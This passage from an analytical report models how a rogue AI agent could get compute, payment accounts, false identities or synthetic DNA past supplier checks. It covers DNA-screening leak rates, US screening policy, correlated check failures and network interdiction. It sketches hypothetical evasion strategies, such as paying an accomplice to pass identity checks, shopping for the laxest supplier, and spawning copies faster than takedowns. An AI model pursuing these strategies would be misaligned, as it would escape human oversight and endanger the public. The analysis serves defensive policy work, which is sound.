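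The researchers had lightly disguised the orders, according to the University of Nebraska's medical centre (UNMC). They were therefore testing whether suppliers would catch someone who made a modest effort to evade screening. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, DC Journal reports. Another supplier also did not ship, but its reason may have been unrelated to screening.

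| Suppliers | Received an order | Shipped | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium members | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Others | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| All | 38 | 36 | 95% |

Consortium members, who promise to screen, did almost as badly as the other suppliers, most of which have made no such promise. The 4-point gap isn't meaningful, because one more refusal among the non-members would have closed it. The overall leak rate is also uncertain, because there were only 38 suppliers. If they were a random sample of the industry, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is bad even at the low end.

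These results are far worse than those of the document checks described earlier, but they are three years old. Suppliers have had time to respond, and the MIT team placed its orders before the software update that Wittmann and colleagues helped write. The update's published results don't show whether a repeat of the MIT test would go better, because the update addressed redesigned proteins and the MIT team ordered fragments of a known virus.

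### Why 97% and 95% can both be true

Wittmann and colleagues tested whether screening software flags dangerous sequences, while Esvelt's team tested whether companies ship dangerous DNA to a doubtful customer. A supplier with excellent software can still ship such an order if it screens only some orders, if its staff approve the order despite a match, or if it accepts what the customer writes on the form without checking it.

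For one supplier chosen at random, the chance that a dangerous order gets through is

leak rate = 1 − (s × d × r)

where s is the share of suppliers that screen at all, d is the share of dangerous orders that their software flags, and r is the share of flagged orders that their staff then refuse. The next table uses 97% for the updated software. The other numbers are invented to show how the three parts interact.

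| Situation | Suppliers that screen (s) | Orders flagged (d) | Flagged orders refused (r) | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Updated software | 80% | 97% | 90% | 30% |
| Perfect software | 80% | 100% | 90% | 28% |
| Updated software, all suppliers screen | 100% | 97% | 90% | 13% |
| The same, and staff refuse every flagged order | 100% | 97% | 100% | 3% |

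The first update helps a great deal. After that, perfecting the software adds only 2 points, while getting the remaining suppliers to screen adds 17. The MIT result implies that s × d × r was only about 5% in late 2023, at least for orders like those. It doesn't show which of the three factors was low, because a supplier that never screened would have shipped the order, and so would one whose software didn't flag it.

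According to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the US government recognised in its October 2023 executive order on AI that there was no way to assess how well screening performs, and it directed agencies to develop one.

Wrongly approving a single order also matters more here than it does for compute. A cloud company that rents an agent one small machine has still kept it from getting a hundred, but a laboratory can copy the DNA from a single tube repeatedly. Limiting the amount sold therefore does little, and screening has to rely on refusing orders, delaying them, or creating a risk that the customer will be reported.

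### Who makes DNA, and who has promised to check

Specialists often repeat an estimate that the consortium's members account for about 80% of the DNA that companies synthesise worldwide. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) report in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that members at the time voluntarily checked their customers and screened orders for double-stranded DNA longer than 200 nucleotide pairs against regulated pathogens. Even then, people were asking whether this was effective and how long companies could afford it.

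For someone who needs only one order filled, the number of companies that would accept it matters more than their share of production, so a small company counts as much as a large one. In the MIT test, non-members outnumbered members by almost two to one, although that ratio reflects the team's choice of suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. It argues that an American screening system alone would reduce the risk but not remove it, because customers can order from abroad, and recommends that the two governments put screening on the agenda of their AI talks.

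Companies that screen pay for software and biologists' time and annoy some customers with questions, while competitors can avoid both problems by not screening. This helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would apply to the whole market. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects, wants the industry to achieve by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers of DNA or DNA-making machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, compared with one in 38 in the MIT test.

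They also don't want public information to make it easy for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is reasonable, but it makes progress harder for outsiders to judge.

### The law in December 2026

No US statute requires DNA suppliers to screen orders, and federal policy instead works through conditions on research funding. The first government guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary, and the industry based its own standards on it, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from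 the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace that framework by August. The replacement didn't come until 5 November 2026, so for eighteen months suppliers couldn't be sure what they would have to do. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe the new policy in detail.

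| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length that triggers screening | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who vouches for a supplier | Mainly the supplier itself | NIST verifies the screening service; the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| Customer checks | Required for sequences of concern | Required |
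| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports them | Screening service also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Records | Supplier keeps them | Supplier keeps them for at least eight years |
| Machines that make DNA | Makers should build in screening | Machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised |

The biggest change is that suppliers, which would have certified their own compliance in 2024, will have to demonstrate it to someone else. NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening services and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A shared reporting system might also let federal investigators notice a customer who tries several companies, which no single supplier can do.

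A laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to police their own purchases.

None of this is in operation yet. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. NIST's duties depend on funding that it may not get. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted whether NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes his comments.

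The policy is also poorly suited to stopping rogue agents, because it restricts what federally funded researchers may buy, and a rogue agent does not depend on federal grants. It would stop such an agent only if suppliers screened their other customers too. Approved suppliers may do this because screening everyone is simpler than sorting funded customers from the rest. NTI expects that some will, but stresses that nothing obliges them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to seek approval. Esvelt hopes companies will extend screening to everyone, and thinks the policy will make misuse of DNA harder even as it stands.

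Congress could remove the dependence on research money. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports that S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has some of the same provisions. The idea has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a letter of 3 June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. But neither bill had passed by mid-November, and NTI is urging sponsors to merge the two and aim for the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

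Trump's 2025 order called for legislative proposals within 180 days. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) praised this as recognition that the executive branch can't cover privately funded work alone.

Other governments are at a similar stage. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require suppliers in the EU to screen orders, but it binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers must meet American conditions to sell to American laboratories and may then apply them everywhere. This should work on large exporters, but it gives small companies that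 sell only at home no reason to screen, and a buyer looking for a lax supplier needs to find only one such company.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Some laboratories can make DNA on a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it, so no supplier sees the sequence. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, thinks the companies that make these machines should screen buyers much as DNA suppliers screen their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

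A DNA synthesizer may run for years and change hands after the check at the point of sale. The 2024 framework therefore also called for manufacturers to build in screening, so that the machine compares each sequence with an up-to-date database before making it. Under the new policy, the machine must get permission from a verified screening service for every job, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved.

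Such a lock is a non-agentic check that works the same way whether a researcher, a thief or software sends the job. If a rogue agent gained control of a laboratory's computers, the lock could be the only remaining obstacle to synthesizing a sequence, because no supplier's staff would be involved.

The lock applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins and one of DiEuliis's co-authors, says that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. The gap should shrink as the older machines wear out, but nobody has published a date by which it will close. Meanwhile, an agent would still need a person to load chemicals and collect the product, and in most laboratories that person would notice a job that nobody had ordered.

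### What an agent can do with a tube of DNA

If every check fails and the DNA is delivered, the agent still has no physical access to it. Turning viral DNA into a virus takes a laboratory, equipment, living cells and somebody who knows how to handle them. Order screening is one barrier among several, and it matters most when the others are weak.

The best evidence on how much of a barrier skill is comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from DNA. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

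AI gave no measurable help with the whole job, but the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. Only nine people in total succeeded, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

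The models also dated from mid-2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later read the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Until then, the natural explanation for the novices' failures was that they lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire only by doing it. If they failed partly because the advice was wrong, a better model could help them more, and models have improved a good deal in the year since. The trial is best read as a measurement of one generation of models, so a reassuring result from it soon goes out of date.

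The novices in the trial are reasonable substitutes for an accomplice whom an agent recruits online, such as Maria, but not for a trained biologist. Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of people already have the skills to make infectious viruses from DNA that anyone can buy. The agent would have to find one of them and deceive or persuade them, which is much harder than paying someone for a selfie. But such a person would have a laboratory, an employer's name and a plausible reason for the purchase, so barriers that seem independent would all fail at once. The supplier would be left with the sequence check and the judgement of whoever reviewed the match.

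Automated laboratories might someday do the accomplice's physical work. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. Over six rounds of experiments, the model tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein, and the cost of ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. The Hindustan Times notes that people still had to keep the laboratory running. The laboratory's owner also chose to take part, so the work provides strong evidence about whether a model can direct experiments but almost no evidence about whether a rogue model could gain access to a laboratory.

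A company that runs experiments for paying customers can provide another check. It can ask who the customer is, and because it handles the DNA itself, it can screen the sequence again before any robot uses it. The new American policy covers purchases of DNA and of the machines that make it. If laboratories for hire become common, the rules will need to cover them too, since an agent could use one without ever receiving the DNA.

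Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak whatever its cause, including one that began without a DNA order.

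## How the number of suppliers and their error rates set the odds

A leak rate gives the odds for one request at one company. A rogue agent may have to pass several checks to get what it wants, which lowers its chance of success, but it can raise that chance by taking a refused request to another company.

### Checks in a row and companies side by side

Suppose a cloud company checks a new customer's identity document, then the payment card, then the phone number, and each check leaks 10% of the requests it should refuse. Suppose also that the checks fail independently, meaning that a customer who slips past one is no more likely to slip past the next. Of 1,000 rogue applications, 100 pass the first check, 10 of those pass the second, and 1 passes the third. The leak rates multiply:

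chance of passing every check = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same rule to layered defences in computer security, and observes that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each one reduces the risk. In this example, each layer reduces it by a factor of ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the rule to argue against relying on any single safety technique. If each technique fails 1% of the time, using five independent ones could reduce the risk from 1% to one in ten billion.

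Now suppose the agent can apply to many companies and needs only one to accept it. If each company leaks a share p of such requests, the chance that all n of them refuse is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 companies each have a leak rate of 1%, the chance that all of them refuse the agent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the agent succeeds about 63% of the time.

| Leak rate at each company | 1 company | 10 companies | 100 companies | 1,000 companies |
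|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Having ten times as many companies roughly cancels a tenfold improvement in the checks. If 100 companies each ran all three of the checks above, each would have a leak rate of 0.1%, and the agent would still get into at least one of them 9.5% of the time.

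If each company has a probability p of wrongly accepting an agent, the agent must approach 1/p companies on average. Findley and colleagues used this calculation to estimate that a customer would need 11.5 approaches to get a shell company without showing documents, because 8.7% of their baseline emails drew such an offer. A customer who wrote to 12 firms would have had about a 66% chance of getting at least one.

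### Where checks fail together

The weak point of these calculations is the assumption that the three checks fail independently. If a false identity comes with a matching document, card and phone number, an application that passes the first check will also pass the other two. Then 100 of the 1,000 applications get through instead of 1, and the leak rate is back at 10%.

Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines it as two or more items failing because of a shared cause. Engineers often describe its extent with beta, the share of failures that come from shared causes. Suppose beta is only 10%, so nine in ten leaks at each check have their own cause. Out of 1,000 applications, 10 carry an identity that satisfies every check, and independent errors let through about one more. The chance of passing all three checks is then 1.1%, eleven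 times the result of multiplying the error rates.

Checks aren't independent just because separate teams built them. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written separately to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults responsible and concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce them. A likely reason for the shared failures is that some inputs are hard for everybody, as an unusually good forgery would be for every document checker.

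Checks that use machine learning can also share their training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how much models fail together by dividing the observed rate at which they all fail by the product of their separate error rates. The result is 1 if the models are independent, and 100 in the example of the single false identity. In the paper's experiments, models that shared training data failed together more than models trained on separate data, even when the two groups had the same individual error rates. A vendor's published error rate therefore doesn't show how much protection a second vendor's product would add. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that systems already in use were all right or all wrong about a case more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

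The overlap between failures can be very large. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports tests in which two AI agents took part in the same missions. When both ran on the same model, they failed together on 36.3% of missions, against 14.6% if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one failed, both failed on 90%. Using models from different vendors reduced the dependence, but even in the arrangement with the weakest link between failures, one agent's odds of failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. These agents were carrying out tasks, not screening customers, so the percentages don't transfer to screening. They are still a good reason to doubt a company that counts one AI model double-checking another as two layers.

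Shared failures can help the gatekeepers when the agent needs only one acceptance. If 100 companies use identical software with a 1% leak rate, and the software gives the same application the same answer everywhere, then applying to all 100 gives the agent the same 1% chance as applying to one, rather than the 63% chance it would have if the companies' errors were independent. But an application that gets past one company gets past all 100. Identical software is therefore better suited to synthetic DNA, where one delivery may be enough to do harm, than to compute, where much of the danger comes from scale. The benefit also shrinks if the agent can submit many different applications, so it matters whether companies remember whom they have refused.

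### What a shared refusal list changes

Suppose an agent tries each of 20 false identities at 50 companies that don't share information. At a leak rate of 1%, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in those 1,000 attempts. If the companies share a list of refused identities, each identity becomes useless after its first refusal. The agent then has 20 attempts and about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, even though no company has improved its own check.

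| Arrangement among the 50 companies | Attempts that count | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 25 share a list and 25 don't | 520 | 99.5% |
| All share, but the list misses a returning identity 10% of the time | 118 on average | 69% |
| All share, and the list misses nobody | 20 | 18% |

A list that only half the companies join achieves almost nothing, because each identity can still try each of the other 25 separately. A list that covers every company but sometimes fails to recognise a returning customer does better but still loses much of the benefit. The companies must also add names accurately, because a mistaken entry would shut a lawful customer out of all 50.

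The price of identities determines how many attempts the agent can afford. If identities cost $50 each, the agent with $300 could buy six and have nothing left for a server. Six identities give it 300 attempts and a 95% chance of success without a shared list, but only six attempts and a chance of about 6% with a perfect one.

These figures assume that each company judges an identity independently, which exaggerates the benefit of sharing. If a forgery fools either all 50 companies or none, the agent has only 20 chances, and its odds are 18% with or without a shared list. The truth probably lies between these two cases. A list also doesn't stop an accomplice like Maria, because her papers are real and no company has a reason to refuse her.

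### From one account to many

Getting one account is enough for an agent that only wants to keep running. To do something large, it needs many accounts at once, and the number it can hold depends on how quickly companies close them:

chips held = accounts opened per day × days each account survives × chips per account

If rogue agents open five accounts a day, each account lasts 10 days and each can rent 8 chips, the total climbs for 10 days and then levels off at 5 × 10 × 8 = 400 chips, because companies are then closing accounts as fast as the agents open them. Companies could reduce the total to 50 by limiting each new account to one chip, or to 40 by closing rogue accounts after a day. A lack of money may keep the total below even 40, because 400 chips at $2 an hour each cost $19,200 a day.

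Better checks at sign-up still limit how many chips rogue agents can hold, even when they can't keep the agents out altogether. At a leak rate of 1%, agents must submit 500 applications a day to open five accounts. If companies cut the leak rate to 0.1%, the same 500 applications would produce an average of one account every two days. The agents would still have a better than 99% chance of opening at least one account within 10 days, but they would hold an average of 40 chips instead of 400, because their holdings fall in proportion to the leak rate.

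Qu and colleagues express the same contest as a race. Copies of an agent persist when

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

where the first rate is how fast new copies come online and the second is how fast suppliers remove existing ones. They give no measured value for either. For a single copy, the condition means that it must set up more than one successor, on average, before somebody closes its account:

successors per copy = applications per day × leak rate × days the account survives

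If the leak rate is 1% and each copy survives for 10 days, it must submit more than 10 applications a day. If companies close rogue accounts after two days, it must submit more than 50. Software can easily send 50 applications a day, but if the companies shared their refusals, each copy would also need that many identities.

Each successor also needs money. The agent that earns $36 a day and spends $34 saves $2 a day, so it takes 17 days to save one day's running costs for a copy, and 150 days to save $300. A cloud company that closed accounts after 10 days would stop this agent from multiplying, however good it was at passing checks. An agent with a large stolen sum could skip the wait, so only the checks and the speed of takedown would slow it.

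The race condition describes averages, but chance matters a great deal while there are few copies. If copies start and stop at random and each leaves two successors on average, a line that begins with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, while a line that begins with 10 has about a 0.1% chance. Closing a few accounts early can therefore end a line that would survive the closure of hundreds later.

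Suppliers may also be able to stop many copies at once. Qu and colleagues describe three ways for copies to hold money: each keeps its own wallet, all share one, or each keeps its own and pays part of its surplus into a common wallet. They expect the two with a common wallet to appear first because developers can profit from them. If every copy paid its bills from one stablecoin wallet, the issuer could cut them all off by freezing a single address.

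### Why the laxest supplier matters most

So far every company has had the same leak rate, but real companies differ. Suppose 99 companies leak 0.1% and one accepts anybody who pays. Their average leak rate is about 1.1%, and putting that into the formula gives an agent that tries all 100 a 67% chance of success, when it is actually certain to succeed. If leak rates differ and the agent can choose where to apply, using the average always understates its chance of success.

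In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian explains why the laxest company may also influence the others. Drawing on the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work, he distinguishes three ways people's efforts can combine to protect a city. If the defence depends on a wall's total strength, everyone's work adds up. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, one builder's effort is enough. If attackers can cross at the wall's lowest point, the builder who does least sets everyone's level of protection. Varian calls this the weakest-link case, and it fits an agent that can choose its supplier.

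In his model, each supplier gains v if the protection holds and pays c for each unit of effort x. It adds effort until one more unit is worth only what it costs:

v × P′(x) = c

where P(x) is the chance that the protection holds and P′(x) is how much a little more effort raises it. To see what this implies, suppose P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so that extra effort keeps removing the same proportion of the remaining leaks. The leak rate a supplier chooses is then c/v. If effort costs $1 a unit, a supplier that would lose $100 from a rogue customer's actions accepts a leak rate of 1%, while one that would lose only $2 accepts 50%. The first supplier gains nothing by staying at 1%, since the agent will go to the second. It relaxes as well, and both end up at 50%. This is the best of many possible outcomes in the model, because each supplier might also do less simply because it expects the other to.

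Real suppliers probably wouldn't relax that far. A large cloud company loses money and reputation if a rogue agent runs on its machines, even if the agent could have gone elsewhere. The model still explains why such a company has little reason to do more than protect itself. It also predicts that protection gets worse as more suppliers with different costs join the market, because the supplier with the highest cost sets the level of protection.

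Varian finds that making suppliers pay for all the harm doesn't generally work in the weakest-link case. A supplier that expects full compensation from somebody else loses nothing from a failure, so it stops making an effort, and one such supplier is enough to make the protection fail. He shows that a standard of due care can work better. Under this standard, a court sets a minimum level of effort, and a supplier pays only if it did less and the protection failed. This supports requiring every supplier to run the same basic check, as the American bills on DNA screening would. But the standard can't bind a supplier in a country where no court will enforce it.

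However, the laxest supplier can sell only as much as it has. One careless firm with 20 chips can keep a small agent running but can't support an operation that needs 400. The total that agents can get is the sum of what every route can supply.

### When closing a route only moves the traffic

Military planners faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when American researchers worked out how to cut rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe with the least effort. The field is now called network interdiction. One side moves as much as it can through a network of links with limited capacity, and the other closes links to reduce that flow as far as possible. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) sets out the mathematics. Small cases need only arithmetic, but the paper reports that large ones are very hard to solve exactly, a finding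 from Wood's earlier *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), on which it builds.

Suppose a group of rogue agents wants to rent as many chips as possible. Accomplices' cards can pay for 20 chips at large cloud providers. The agents can also pay in crypto, which one payment processor converts into dollars for two kinds of seller. The processor will convert enough to pay for 60 chips, and either kind of seller could supply all 60.

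```
agents --- cards (20) -----------------> large clouds

agents --- crypto --- processor (60) --> small firms (60)
                            |
                            +----------> marketplaces (60)
```

| What gatekeepers close | Chips the agents can still rent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Small firms | 80 |
| Marketplaces | 80 |
| Large clouds | 60 |
| Small firms and marketplaces | 20 |
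| The processor | 20 |
| The processor and large clouds | 0 |

Closing the small firms has no effect, because the agents spend the same money at the marketplaces instead, but closing the processor removes 60 chips at once.

A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the agents from all the chips. The most the agents can rent equals the total capacity of the links in the smallest cut, called the minimum cut. Here the minimum cut consists of the cards and the processor, with a capacity of 20 + 60 = 80. Small firms and marketplaces belong to a different cut with a capacity of 140. If gatekeepers close one of them, that cut still has a capacity of 80, which is as much as the agents could rent before. Royset and Wood prove that the best set of closures always lies within a single cut, so gatekeepers who spread closures across different cuts may waste much of their effort.

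Gatekeepers can also limit a route without closing it. Suppose the minimum cut has capacity C and every unit of capacity is equally hard to remove. *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks* (2019) gives the flow that remains after removing B units from that cut as C − B, or zero if B is larger than C. Reducing payments through the processor by 30 chips' worth would leave the agents with 50 chips, while the same reduction at the marketplaces would leave them with 80.

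Real refusals sometimes fail, and Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998) model this by giving each attempted closure a probability of success. Suppose that probability is 90%. Trying to close the processor leaves the agents with 20 chips nine times in ten and 80 otherwise, for an average of 26. Trying to close both small firms and marketplaces fully succeeds only 81% of the time and leaves an average of 31 chips. It is therefore better to check the single step that both routes share, which also takes one check instead of two.

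The agents and their suppliers may then build new routes. Kosmas, Sharkey and colleagues (2020), in *Interdicting Restructuring Networks with Applications in Illicit Trafficking*, study drug networks that can replace what the police remove. In one small example, the police can remove one customer from a network of one supplier, three dealers and their customers. If the network couldn't change, the best target would be a customer who buys up to 4 units. But losing that customer prompts a new connection, and the network then sells more than before. Removing a customer who buys up to 7 units would be better, because the new connections would lead only to people who already buy all they can. If the police could remove only the 4-unit customers, they would do best to remove nobody.

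Kosmas and colleagues show that new links add nothing unless they cross the minimum cut and reach somewhere useful. They conclude that removing low-level participants makes little difference when the network can easily replace them. Similarly, most of the spam sellers in the payments study found another bank after a complaint.

The value of closing a route therefore depends on how long it takes to replace. If sellers need five days to find another payment processor after the first one is closed, the agents lose the use of 60 chips for five days, or 300 chip-days. If sellers need six weeks, the agents lose 2,520 chip-days. When a cloud account is closed, the agents lose almost nothing if they can open another in minutes.

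The gatekeepers also need to know what the network looks like. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) points out that many different networks can fit the same overall observations. This is a serious problem for compute because nobody has a complete list of sellers. A regulator who didn't know about the marketplaces in the example would expect closing the small firms to remove 60 chips, when it would actually remove none.

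### The odds for compute, payments, identity and DNA

The next table applies these formulas, using numbers from the earlier sections where they exist and assumed values for the rest. The calculations assume that suppliers are independent and don't share refusals.

| What the agent asks for | Leak rate | Suppliers tried | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small chip rental | 5% (assumed) | 50 (assumed) | 92% |
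| A merchant account for risky sales | 10% (assumed) | 13 (measured in 2011) | 75% |
| An account using a forged document, good software | 1% (measured) | 20 (assumed) | 18% |
| The same, poor software | 14% (measured) | 20 (assumed) | 95% |
| A shell company without documents | 8.7% (measured in 2011–12) | 50 (assumed) | 99% |
| DNA, as in the MIT test | 95% (measured in 2023) | 2 (assumed) | over 99% |
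| DNA, if all suppliers screen and refuse every match | 3% (assumed) | 38 (number in the MIT test) | 69% |

The figure for chip rentals is the least reliable, because researchers have measured neither the number of sellers nor their leak rate. The assumed leak rate may be too low. One person rented 24 powerful chips without an identity check. If even one of the 50 sellers rents to every paying customer this way, the agent's chance is 100% once it has a means of payment that the seller accepts. For small orders, better identity checks at the other 49 would then make no difference. To keep the agent's chance to 10%, all 50 sellers would need a leak rate of about 0.2%.

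For payments, the table covers only merchant accounts, because nobody has to approve a crypto wallet. The 13 banks are those that handled the spam researchers' purchases, so the number is measured but old, and it may omit banks the researchers never encountered. An agent may also run out of money before it can try all 13. If each application takes at least five days and the agent applies to one bank at a time, an agent with $300, no income and costs of $34 a day can complete only one application, which cuts its chance of getting an account from 75% to 10%.

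The identity figures have the best evidence. They cover only the document check, and most services that run one also check for a live face. With good software, the document check lets through about 1% of forgeries and the live-person check about 1.7%. A forger would then pass both about 0.017% of the time, and an agent that tried 20 services would have about a 0.3% chance of success. With poor document software and a live-person check at NIST's limit of 7%, the same agent's chance is about 18%. Both results are probably too low, because an agent that is good at one kind of forgery may well be good at the other, and the two checks would then fail together. Matching the face to the document is even more doubtful as an extra check, because it relies on the photograph that the document check has already accepted.

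An agent that accepted an offer of a shell company would still have to get the company a bank account.

DNA screening needs a very low error rate because a single successful order may be enough. In the MIT test, suppliers' leak rate was so high that a buyer would hardly have needed a second attempt. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, which would be a large improvement. Yet if the other 10% shipped such an order, a buyer who tried 38 suppliers would still have about a 98% chance of receiving it. To keep that chance below 10%, the leak rate would have to be under 0.3%.

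The real odds could be better than this for two reasons. Suppliers that use the same screening software will tend to catch the same orders, so a buyer refused by one is more likely to be refused by another. The new American policy would also send flagged orders to federal authorities. If the first refusal always led investigators to the buyer in time, the buyer would have only one attempt, and at a leak rate of 10% it would fail nine times in ten. That would require someone to read the report and act on it before the next supplier ships.

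## What a fixed check can do without judgement

The odds in the last section are based on a constant leak rate for each company. But a rogue agent can change its application after a refusal, so a rate that testers measure today may not hold next month. How well a fixed check continues to work depends on how fast people revise it and how much the agent must pay to fake what the check tests.

### Judging a case and revising a rule

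A fixed check can't adapt to the case in front of it the way a biologist can when she reviews a DNA order and lets each answer from the customer affect what she asks next. It can still improve from month to month if people find out what it missed and release new versions. The makers of DNA screening software did this when they updated their products to recognise redesigned proteins.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, measured how much such a revision can matter. They took 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list and trained a filter that adds up how strongly each word suggests spam. Then they simulated a spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked and could make small changes to each message. Each change lost him 1 point and each message that got through earned him 20, so he would make at most 20 changes to a message.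 They then built a revised filter designed to identify which messages such a spammer would have changed, and how.

| | Spam missed (of 481) | Lawful email blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, before the spammer adapts | 94 (20%) | 2 |
| Original filter, after he adapts | 481 (100%) | 2 |
| Revised filter | 93 (19%) | 0 |

The original filter's leak rate rose from 20% to 100% without any change to the filter. The revised filter brought the rate back to 20% and ended the false alarms. It rated a lawful message that looked a little like spam as less suspicious, because a real spammer would have changed it. The spammer got fewer messages through when he had to preserve their meaning. The original filter then missed 408 of them, and the revised filter missed 164.

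These results make the revised filter look better than it is, because each side knew the other's costs and the spammer didn't expect a revision. When Dalvi and colleagues let the contest run for more rounds, the filter's performance in one version kept swinging between two levels. They concluded that filters of this kind "will always require regular human intervention".

The average leak rate therefore depends on two speeds. If attackers need a days to adapt after each revision, and the people who maintain the filter need m days to respond, then

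average leak rate = (a × 20% + m × 100%) / (a + m)

If the attackers and the maintainers each take 10 days, the average is 60%. If the maintainers respond within a day, it falls to 27%. If the attackers need one day and the maintainers need ten, it is 93%. These times are invented, but an AI agent could plausibly adapt within hours, and few companies revise their checks that often.

### What acceptance is worth and what faking costs

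The formula assumes that an attacker can always afford to adapt. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer left a message alone whenever changing it would cost more than it would earn, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, built a method for designing rules around the same condition. A gatekeeper publishes a rule. An applicant reads it and can change his application from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance scores +1 and refusal −1, so acceptance improves his score by 2, and he makes the change only if

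c(x, y) < 2

A school might select pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success quite well. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books, because books are cheap. A spammer could also remove a link to malicious software to get past a filter, but the message would then be useless to him.

The same condition can be worked out for an agent that earns $36 a day and spends $34. It gains $2 a day, so a cloud account that lasts 30 days before the company closes it is worth $60. Maria, the accomplice from the identity section, charges $50 to open one. The agent pays her and comes out $10 ahead, so the identity check fails even though it correctly recognises Maria every time. If the company closed rogue accounts after 20 days, an account would be worth only $40, and paying Maria would lose money. The rule holds when

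price of faking > daily gain × days the account survives

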